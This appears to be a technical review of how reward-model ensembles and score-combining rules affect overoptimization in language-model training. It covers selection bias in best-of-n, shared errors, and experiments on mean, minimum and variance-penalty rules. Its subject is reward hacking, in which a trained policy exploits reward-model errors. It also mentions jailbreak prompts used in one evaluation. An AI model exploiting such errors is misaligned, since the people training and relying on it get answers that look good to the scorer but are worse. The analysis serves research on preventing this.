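Independent normal noise cannot by itself explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because a policy optimized for high error may also pick up features that make answers worse.

They give an example in which error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, yet selection still fails. Quality is normal with variance 1. The score is exactly right for answers more than one standard deviation from average quality, and it has a normal error with variance 4 for all the others. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, because truly excellent answers are much rarer. As the threshold for selection rises, the chosen answers' quality approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, instead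 of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers, the better ones need a smaller error to pass the threshold.)

Selection does harm when errors vary most among bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their variance depends on answer quality, best-of-n converges, as n grows, on answers of the quality with the largest error variance. If that quality is below average, the result is worse than picking at random. In one set of simulations, quality fell by up to 1.94 standard deviations from its peak by n = 512. The score's overall rank accuracy reached 0.83 in one of the cases that failed, so a good average benchmark result would not have revealed the problem.

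Reward models may well be more erratic on strange or broken answers, since these are less like their training data than competent ones. Combining models with different weaknesses would partly correct these errors, but models trained on the same comparisons may all be erratic on the same bad answers. A single error correlation ρ, averaged over all answers, would hide this.

### Training that reacts to the scores

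Reinforcement learning also selects for error, and can do so much more strongly than best-of-n when the KL penalty is small. In the closed form given earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β), up to rescaling. If errors are normal and independent of quality, this shifts their average from 0 to v/β. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, one model would overrate the trained policy's answers by 10 points on average, five models with ρ = 0.6 would overrate them by 6.8, and five independent models by 2.

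For the five correlated models, 6.8 points is more than eight standard deviations of their average error. Errors that large practically never occur on the starting policy's answers, so no realistic test on those answers can show whether the normal distribution still describes errors of that size.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the bound for best-of-n still holds if each new answer depends on the scores of earlier ones, as when a program revises its best earlier attempt. But given everything so far, the next answer's error must still average zero and have tails no heavier than before. Training tends to break this condition because it moves the policy toward whatever the ensemble overrates.

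For example, suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers contain long lists. Every member overrates those answers by 0.9 points and underrates the rest by 0.1, so the errors average zero. If training raises the share of answers with lists to 90%, the average error becomes 0.8, even before anyone picks the best of several answers. The reward models have not changed, but a developer who still assumed that their errors average zero would be wrong about almost every answer. To keep the estimate of v valid, the developer has to measure errors again on the current policy's answers, using an anchor each time. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab do not claim that their bound covers unrestricted policy training.

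### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured how errors grow with n for trained reward models, treating a held-out reward model's scores as true quality. For one reward model, the average largest error rose from 0.23 with two answers to 1.16 with 32. The errors grew with n as expected but stayed well below the formula's bounds of 0.99 and 2.22, calculated with v estimated from the data.

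A larger audit compared one reward model with an ensemble of four from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families. Two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen-0.5B, each wrote answers to 200 test prompts, and the ensemble picked the best of 32 for each prompt. A held-out reward model from the Llama family again served as the measure of true quality.

| Policy | Reward models | Effective number | Overstatement | Lost quality |
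|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Overstatement fell by 33% with one policy and 46% with the other, but lost quality fell by only 10% and 16%. The falls differ because an ensemble can reduce overstatement without choosing better answers. With SmolLM2, overstatement fell by 0.39 and lost quality by 0.18. The ensemble doesn't change the best available answer, so the chosen answers improved by 0.18. The other 0.21 of the fall in overstatement came from lower winning scores, since averaging pulls extreme scores toward the middle. With Qwen, too, better answers account for slightly less than half of the fall in overstatement. A developer who judged the ensemble only by that fall would overestimate its benefit.

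The audit tested only one ensemble of four models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of models from the effect of which models were used. The effective number of about 1.5 may also be too low, since noise in the held-out reward model looks like error shared by all four.

The test on school mathematics described earlier avoids both problems. It used exact answer checks and every subset of five reward models, all scoring the same 32 answers from SmolLM2-360M. The plain mean of all five models chose a correct answer for 12 of the 120 held-out problems. The covariance weights, the minimum and a penalty on spread each chose correctly for 13, and the single model that had done best on separate data did so for 9. The 95% interval for every difference from the mean included zero, so no rule reliably beat the mean.

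Using five models helped slightly. Selecting answers by their mean score yielded a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model's score did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The mean score also overstated the quality of the selected answers less. But the ensemble still selected a wrong answer for most of the 44 problems, out of 120, where at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

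This is weak evidence about larger systems. The policy solved too few problems to reveal a modest difference between rules. A stronger policy would produce more correct answers to choose from, and its mistakes might be harder for reward models to recognize. The audit with two policies covers more than mathematics, but neither policy has more than half a billion parameters.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee for real data. Their certificate replaces the Gaussian assumption with a known range for the scores and estimates the error variance with two anchors. On the mathematics problems, it was uninformative in all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and n. It guaranteed only that selection loses at most 1, which is always true when quality is marked as 0 or 1. This was partly because the small sample required a wide margin, as described earlier. But even if the variance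 were known to equal the typical estimate of 0.017, the paper's formula would still give a limit of 1 for 32 answers, because the certificate has to allow for rare errors as large as the score range permits.

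## Rules for combining scores, from the mean to the minimum

Suppose four reward models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer 5, 5, −1 and −1. Both answers average 2, but many developers would rather trust the first. Selecting answers by score favors overrated ones, and an answer is more likely to be overrated when the models disagree about it. Developers who reason this way replace the mean with a conservative rule, which lowers an answer's combined score when the models disagree.

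### Five common rules

In the table, R is the mean of the members' scores and D is their variance. The last column gives the error variance of the combined score as a fraction of a single model's error variance, for five members whose errors are normal with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6. It excludes any constant that a rule subtracts from every answer's score, since that does not affect which answer scores highest.

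| Rule | Combined score | Error variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | R | 68% |
| Median | the middle score | 71% |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 78% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | R − √D | 72% |
| Mean minus λ times variance | R − λD | 69% (λ = 0.5) |

The mean does best here because the errors are normal and equally large on every answer. Under these conditions, the spread of the scores is statistically independent of the error in their mean, so a penalty on spread only adds noise. The minimum does worst, making five models equivalent to 1.28 independent ones, compared with 1.47 for the mean.

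The mean does badly when one member is wildly wrong. In an ensemble of five, a member that overrates an answer by 10 points raises the mean by 2 points. The median hardly moves, and it tolerates two wildly wrong members out of five. But if only two of the five members correctly give a bad answer low scores, those scores have almost no effect on the median either.

Taking the minimum means trusting low scores over high ones. The combined score does not overrate an answer as long as at least one member does not overrate it. However, a single member that underrates a good answer can give it a low combined score. The minimum also works only if the members have the same prompt constants. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this for an ensemble of policies, using each policy's log probability ratio to the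 starting policy as a score. It subtracts each member's average score on held-out answers to the same prompt before taking the minimum.

Subtracting the standard deviation treats the spread as a margin of error. A similar rule uses the lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range in which an answer's true score plausibly lies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a bound for best-of-n, calculated from the statistical uncertainty in the reward model's fitted parameters instead of from an ensemble.

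The variance penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, so doubling the gaps between the members' scores quadruples D. The penalty's weight λ depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, λ must be halved to keep the same ranking.

Under both penalties, raising one member's score can lower the combined score. If five members score an answer 0, every rule gives 0. If one of them scores it 5 instead, the mean is 1, the variance 4 and the standard deviation 2. Subtracting either the standard deviation or half the variance then gives −1, which is lower than any member's score. Under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, raising a member's score lowers the combined score once that member is more than one point above the mean. This is useful if the high score is a mistake, but harmful if the other four members missed something good.

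Conservative rules can choose better answers than the mean does when the models' individual errors are larger on some answers than on others. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer's average score R equals its quality plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance v. The best estimate of quality is then R/(1 + v). An answer with R = 2.5 and v = 1 has an expected quality of 1.25, while one with R = 2.0 and v = 0.1 has an expected quality of 1.82. The mean picks the first answer, but a suitable penalty on the models' disagreement, D, picks the better second one. However, v includes the error the models share, while D reflects only their individual errors, so the penalty helps only to the extent that D is larger on answers where v is larger.

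### A formula that links the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all special cases or approximations of one formula. Imagine an adversary who wants to make an answer's combined score as low as possible. The adversary can replace the equal weights on the J members with any weights wⱼ that are not negative and sum to one, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The combined score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

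minimize over w: Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ + β Σⱼ wⱼ log(J·wⱼ)

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights constrained to sum to one, makes wⱼ proportional to exp(−rⱼ/β), so lower scores get more weight. For these weights,

β log(J·wⱼ) = −rⱼ − β log[(1/J) Σₖ exp(−rₖ/β)]

When this goes back into the total, the scores cancel and leave

combined score = −β log[(1/J) Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/β)]

More generally, the score is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over whatever distribution describes the uncertain reward r.

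If β is very large, changing the weights costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score almost for free, and the formula gives the minimum. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)), so the combined score is exactly

μ − s²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is only an approximation, which can be poor when a few members disagree sharply with the rest. For example, if eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

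| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |

At β = 1, the exact calculation is −log(0.8·e⁻² + 0.2·e) = 0.43, and the two low-scoring models have 83% of the weight. The approximation is too lenient here because it treats the scores as symmetric around their mean. At β = 0.25 it is too harsh: it gives −1.48, although no model scores the answer below −1. The exact formula always stays between the minimum and the mean. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by J − 1, which would change the approximate values to 0.60 and −1.80.)

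Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and because a few members give little information about the shape of the distribution. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, and they calculate that an estimate from five has a typical relative error of 71%.

The formula lowers scores for uncertainty only because it assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, which averages the factors exp(r/β) that the possible rewards contribute to the answer's weight in the policy. The resulting score, +β log E[exp(r/β)], is never below the mean, and for the ten models at β = 1 it is 1.79. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimization tends to select answers whose scores are too high. The paper is purely theoretical and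 does not test which version trains better policies.

### The founding experiment

The best-known evidence for conservative rules comes from Coste and colleagues, who describe their study as the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language-model training. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, all from the open Pythia family. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better one. The researchers kept these labels in one version of the data and flipped 25% of them in another to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

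Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty with each reward model used alone. They applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, and trained policies with PPO, usually for 3,000 steps. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings, differing only in the random seed. The models agreed with held-out labels 60% to 75% of the time.

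With 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-n with an ensemble reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the single-model average when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were flipped. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance led to no overoptimization in either case. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped, but it still did better than the single models.

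Percentages of a gold score are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model gave the ensemble's answer a higher score than a single model's answer to the same prompt. The table gives these win rates for reward models trained with 25% label noise.

| Method | Reward model size | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
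| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using an ensemble, and the choice of rule added little. With 44-million-parameter models, the minimum won 58.3% of the time, close to the mean's win rate. The rule mattered more in PPO, where the variance penalty added 7 to 8 percentage points and averaging the smallest models was barely better than using a single one. Win rates varied by 3 to 4 points across the five single models used for comparison, so the PPO differences are suggestive but not precise.

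With PPO and no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss in performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score considerably. For the mean with noisy labels, the best weight was 0.1. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a weight of 0.01, the ensemble rules' performance remained stable.

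Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Many values of λ worked about equally well, and ensembles still helped with larger reward models, more comparisons or 35% label noise.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty. With a KL weight of 0.01, their formula would set λ to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. An answer whose scores had a variance of only 0.1 would then lose 5 points. Hahami and colleagues note that the two weights have different roles and need not be equal, and these results are a good reason to choose them separately.

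The single reward models behaved differently even though they were trained with only the seed changed. In best-of-n, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Some of the harmful errors were therefore specific to individual models, and an ensemble can reduce errors of that kind. Validation loss on held-out comparisons, the usual test, did not predict which model was safest.

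### What the gold-model design leaves out

In this experiment, the gold model both labelled the comparisons and scored the results. Its preferences counted as true quality, so the clean labels could not be biased. The flipped labels were wrong at random, whereas human labels may consistently favor long, confident or flattering answers. The experiment leaves out the shared error that comes from biased labels, so it cannot show whether any combining rule protects against that error.

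The reward models could still share errors from their common base model, and any error that the gold model also made would count as quality. The reported gains therefore show that ensembles matched the gold model's preferences better than single models did, but not necessarily that they matched human preferences better.

In one sample, asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves less and named the right airport, but one placed it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. Coste and colleagues describe the answers from conservative training as strong, and those answers are easier to read. But small reward models probably cannot check a distance, and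 disagreement among five models that all lack a fact cannot supply it. A later section covers Eisenstein and colleagues' tests of ensembles on human-labelled data.

### Why caution does not remove a shared error

Suppose every member overrates an answer by the same amount, c. The mean, median and minimum all rise by c. Both penalized scores also rise by c, because the spread does not change. The result of the linking formula also rises by c, because each exponential gains the same factor, exp(−c/β). All these rules therefore pass on a shared error in full and can change only the effect of individual errors. If shared and individual errors are independent, no rule in the table can reduce the error variance below that of the shared error, ρσ².

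The adversary in the formula has the same limitation. It can move weight to the member with the lowest score but cannot produce a score below that one. If every member's score is too high, the adversary's worst case is also too high.

Conservative rules make the result worse in the earlier example of five models that agree on the wrong answer. All five models overrate answer A by about 1.5 points, while their errors on answer B cancel out.

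| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Mean minus 0.5 times variance | 1.998 | 1.5 | 0.498 |
| True quality | 0.5 | 1.7 | −1.2 |

Every rule picks A, the worse answer, and the conservative rules give it a larger lead than the mean does. The size of the lead doesn't matter in best-of-2, where A wins anyway, but it does in reinforcement learning. With a KL weight of 1, the optimal policy multiplies A's odds relative to B by 1.35 under the mean and by 3.0 under the minimum. Conservative training moves the policy toward answers on which the members agree, including those they all overrate.

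Shared and individual errors may also grow together, especially on unfamiliar answers. A penalty on spread then lowers the score of an overrated answer, but the correction can be far too small. In the earlier example of three models that add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per 100 words, an answer of 1,000 words gets 9, 10 and 11 points for length, and one of 300 words gets 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3. If the two answers are equally good, the mean overrates the longer one by 7 points relative to the shorter. The minimum still overrates it by 6.3 points, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 by 6.7. Removing the advantage would require a λ of about 11.5, and a penalty that large would also rule out many good answers on which the models disagree.

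Protection against shared error requires a stronger adversary, one that can consider rewards outside the ensemble. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a worst-case reward, subject to an assumed correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. Unless the adversary's choice of reward is restricted further, any policy that ever does something missing from the reference data can look as bad as any other. The paper's default measure of worst-case performance therefore excludes such behavior, even though a reward model's scores are least reliable there. The developer also has to choose r, and the scores alone cannot show which value is right because, as noted earlier, the same scores fit many different true rewards. Its experiments use values from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of five settings, including language-model training.

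Defenders of conservative rules can reply that these rules are meant to guard against a single faulty member and do so well. Suppose all five members score a good answer 1, while four members score a bad answer 0 and the fifth scores it 8. The mean prefers the bad answer, 1.6 to 1. The minimum gives the bad answer 0, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −1.6, and subtracting half the variance gives −3.5, so all three rules prefer the good answer, as does the median. A policy trained on the mean could learn to produce more and more answers of the kind the fifth member overrates.

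Coste and colleagues found signs of this in PPO. When they trained on the mean, the variance of the members' scores grew almost threefold with clean labels and about two and a half times with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward answers on which the members disagreed, and even a small penalty largely prevented this. The defense therefore helps, but how much it helps depends on how much of the harmful error is specific to individual members. An ensemble whose members differ only in seed can have one faulty member, as the experiment showed, but its members also share most of their training.

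### Recent tests in policy training

Best-of-n tests give little reason to prefer one rule over another. In the audit with exact answer checks described in the previous section, Afrin and Shihab found that no rule reliably beat the mean. Policy training is a harder test because the policy can keep moving toward whatever the combined score rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that averaging scores from evaluators in several model families does not prevent overoptimization. During training, a Qwen policy's reward was the average log probability that four language models assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The four evaluators were the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The reward curve was smoother than with a single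 evaluator, but the outcome was similar.

Averaging log probabilities is already fairly conservative. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. One low score can therefore reduce the reward considerably. The policy overoptimized anyway, which suggests that it found wrong solutions that the evaluators all scored highly, although the test did not include the minimum or a variance penalty.

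Collecting new comparisons may help more than changing the rule. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward model fitting and policy training, with a design close to that of Coste and colleagues. In each round they labelled answers from the latest policy, fitted a new reward model, and trained the next policy on the newest reward model alone, on the mean or minimum of all the reward models so far, or on a model with their averaged weights. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after four rounds under every design. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. New comparisons can correct errors that every earlier member shares, which no combining rule can do, but here too the gold model supplied the labels.

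The most direct recent comparison of rules comes from Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical prompts, each with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria. GPT-4o mini judged whether an answer met each criterion. The researchers standardized the marks for each criterion across 16 answers to the prompt and then combined them. They tested the mean, the minimum, a variance penalty with λ = 1, and a soft minimum, which is the linking formula with β lowered from 2 to 0.5 during training. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, after 300 training steps, averaged over five runs.

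| Rule | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.157 |
| Variance penalty | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum and the minimum both did better than the mean at every size, although the minimum's lead was small at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The variance penalty was the worst rule at 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.084. Much of the difference between rules arose late in training. At each run's best checkpoint, the four rules scored between 0.172 and 0.180 with the smallest model. With the largest, the soft minimum scored 0.254 and the mean 0.207. A developer who could stop training at the best checkpoint would therefore gain less from changing the rule.

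The soft minimum also needed tuning. Montero and colleagues chose its schedule by testing 7-billion-parameter models on HealthBench itself, so the results at that size are biased in its favor. They kept the same settings for the other two sizes, so those comparisons are more informative. In single runs during tuning, the chosen schedule reached a final score of 0.204, while one that started from β = 1 instead of 2 ended at 0.000. A simpler baseline, in which the judge gave each answer one overall mark, scored 0.160 at 7 billion parameters, slightly more than the soft minimum.

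These results provide little evidence about errors in a reward model ensemble, because the criteria measure different things. An answer can be accurate but incomplete, and its low mark for completeness then reflects a real fault that the mean would hide. Conservative rules may do well here because they stop a policy from making up for one fault with strengths elsewhere. The same judge also gave all the marks, so if it wrongly favored confident answers on every criterion, no rule in the comparison would correct that.

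Montero and colleagues directly tested one kind of error by adding random noise to the marks for one criterion in the 3-billion-parameter setting. When they flipped each mark with probability one half, which left the marks with no information, the minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. A noisy signal is often the lowest one by chance, so the minimum tends to depend most on the least reliable source. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01 in either direction, too little to detect any harm. But the noise did not depend on what the answers said, so the policy could not exploit it. The test did not cover errors tied to a feature that a policy can learn to produce, such as length.

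## Combining signals that measure different things

Suppose two reward models give an answer scores of 3 and −1. If both estimate overall quality, at least one is wrong, and the average of 1 is a sensible estimate. But if one measures helpfulness and the other harmlessness, both may be right, because the answer could be clear instructions for something dangerous. The average would then hide the danger. Better reward models would narrow the gap in the first case but not in the second. Since the scores are the same in both cases, a developer has to know what each one measures before choosing how to combine them.

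### Preferences hidden in the comparisons

A single set of comparisons can also mix different standards. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler was or which instructions they followed. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks each answer by its Borda count, which is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another answer.

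Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning it lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out. If these are the only two answers, the fitted reward model scores the answer without the grant 1.4 points higher. An ensemble would not reveal the problem, because every member learns the same majority preference.

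Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how strongly. If the grant information were worth only two points to low-income students, the comparisons would be the same, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone. The usual fit does recover it if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Careless mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but opinions about the Pell Grant do not.

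Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here s represents variation in the labels, or aleatoric uncertainty, so it need not shrink as data accumulates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which standard each labeler had used. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected the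 mix of two standards.

The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. All the models in the table were trained on both kinds of label.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
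| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same model, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for fixed score levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring an answer by the low end of its range worked because the harmful answers were good by one standard and bad by the other. The same rule would wrongly leave out the Pell Grant information. Including it scores −1 for most students, so the 1st percentile is −1, lower than the 0 for leaving it out. Taking the minimum across groups of users has the same effect, because it lets any group that objects veto the answer. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but not for a paragraph that most students can skip.

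### The case for a single reward

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn what each user prefers instead of treating disagreement among labelers as noise. If 60% of labelers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled labels will give direct answers and serve the 40% badly.

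Defenders of a single reward can reply that a developer who releases one model for everyone must settle on one way of behaving, so keeping the preferences separate only postpones the choice. Personalization is also expensive at scale, and it could trap users in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate. Some disagreements are also about facts rather than taste. When two labelers disagree about whether a date is correct, one of them is wrong, and a model should not learn to give each the date they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging how strongly people feel can give the most influence to people with extreme preferences.

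Gârbacea accepts part of this reply and would keep universal safety constraints. The remaining dispute is largely about tone, length and level of detail, which a system that knows its user has good reason to adapt. The case for a common standard is stronger for safety and factual accuracy.

### Putting scores on a common scale

When developers know what each signal measures, they usually fit a separate reward model to each and add the scores with chosen weights. The weights can be misleading if the scores have different scales. For example, if helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and accuracy from 0 to 1, equal weights can give helpfulness much more influence on the total.

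| Answer | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Plain sum | Sum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −0.30 |
| B | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 1.69 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |

The plain sum picks A, which is almost entirely inaccurate. Helpfulness counts about 13 times as much as accuracy in that sum, even with equal weights, because its standard deviation is 4.32 and accuracy's is 0.33. The last column subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding, and B then wins easily. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, uses this kind of scaling because a signal with high variance can otherwise dominate the sum.

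Scaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the three accuracy scores were 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50, dividing by their standard deviation would give them the same influence as scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. A developer can reduce this risk by calculating the standard deviation over many prompts instead of over a few answers to a single prompt.

### Requiring an answer to be good in every respect

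Even when rewards are on a common scale, adding them lets a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, aim instead for answers that are good in every respect. They call an answer good in one respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score, r_ref is the reference answer's score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

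If the judgments are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability that the answer is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

combined score = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref)

With a KL weight of 1, training on this score ideally multiplies each answer's old probability by its probability of being good in every respect, up to rescaling. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so ordinary training would treat them alike. Training on the transformed scores favors the first by a factor of (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.99), or about 1.8.

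The transformation also limits the reward for very high scores. With raw scores and the same KL weight, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the trained policy's odds of producing it by 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies those odds by only 1.01. If all the reward models overrate an answer that is only as good as the reference, each can raise the combined score by at most log 2 (0.69), however large its error. The mean and the conservative rules in the previous section have no such limit. But errors that lift a poor answer toward the reference still raise the combined score by almost their full size. Transforming a single reward model's scores also cannot change which answer best-of-n picks.

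Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 using two reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They used a larger reward model to judge whether each answer beat the starting policy's median on both. The transformed sum produced such answers more often than the best of nine weighted sums, in best-of-n and at every KL divergence in reinforcement learning. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference dataset, so the test could not reveal biases in the labels. The test also defined success as being good in both respects, which is what the transformation is designed to achieve.

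In a test on helpfulness alone, using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than using raw scores. The Bradley-Terry constant differs between prompts, so a score of zero can be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Wang and colleagues estimated a reference for each prompt from the scores of sampled answers. A higher reference for one signal makes training focus more on that signal, so references take the place of weights.

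The formula is unsuitable for reward models that all measure the same thing. If five near-identical models each give an answer a 90% chance of beating the reference, the formula treats these as five separate requirements and gives a joint probability of 59%, although the correct figure is close to 90%.

### Capping each signal

A developer can also stop training a model to increase a signal once that signal is no longer a useful guide to quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as that line, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and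 variety as a proxy for true quality.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either of two rewards alone, true quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. If the two rewards are correlated, training on one can also raise the other, so a proxy point found for one reward alone may be wrong when training uses both. To check, they fitted a surface showing how true quality depended on both rewards. Its highest point was at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and using that pair as targets gave better results. The researchers attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards, but they tested only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation. They also studied correlation between the rewards' scores, not between their errors.

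Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its target and stay there. During training, a reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it, even to negative values. With ten preliminary tuning runs for each method, this one beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and it remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Maximizing the weighted sum with an upper limit on each reward did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

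The method needs an anchor, a measure of true quality, to find the targets. It could limit the damage from shared errors because the anchor shows where rising scores stop bringing better answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, using a gold model to locate the peak in several runs and choosing the most cautious result. The original experiment used two rewards and a very small model, so it gives little evidence about how well caps work with many learned reward models.

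### Several rewards in group-based training

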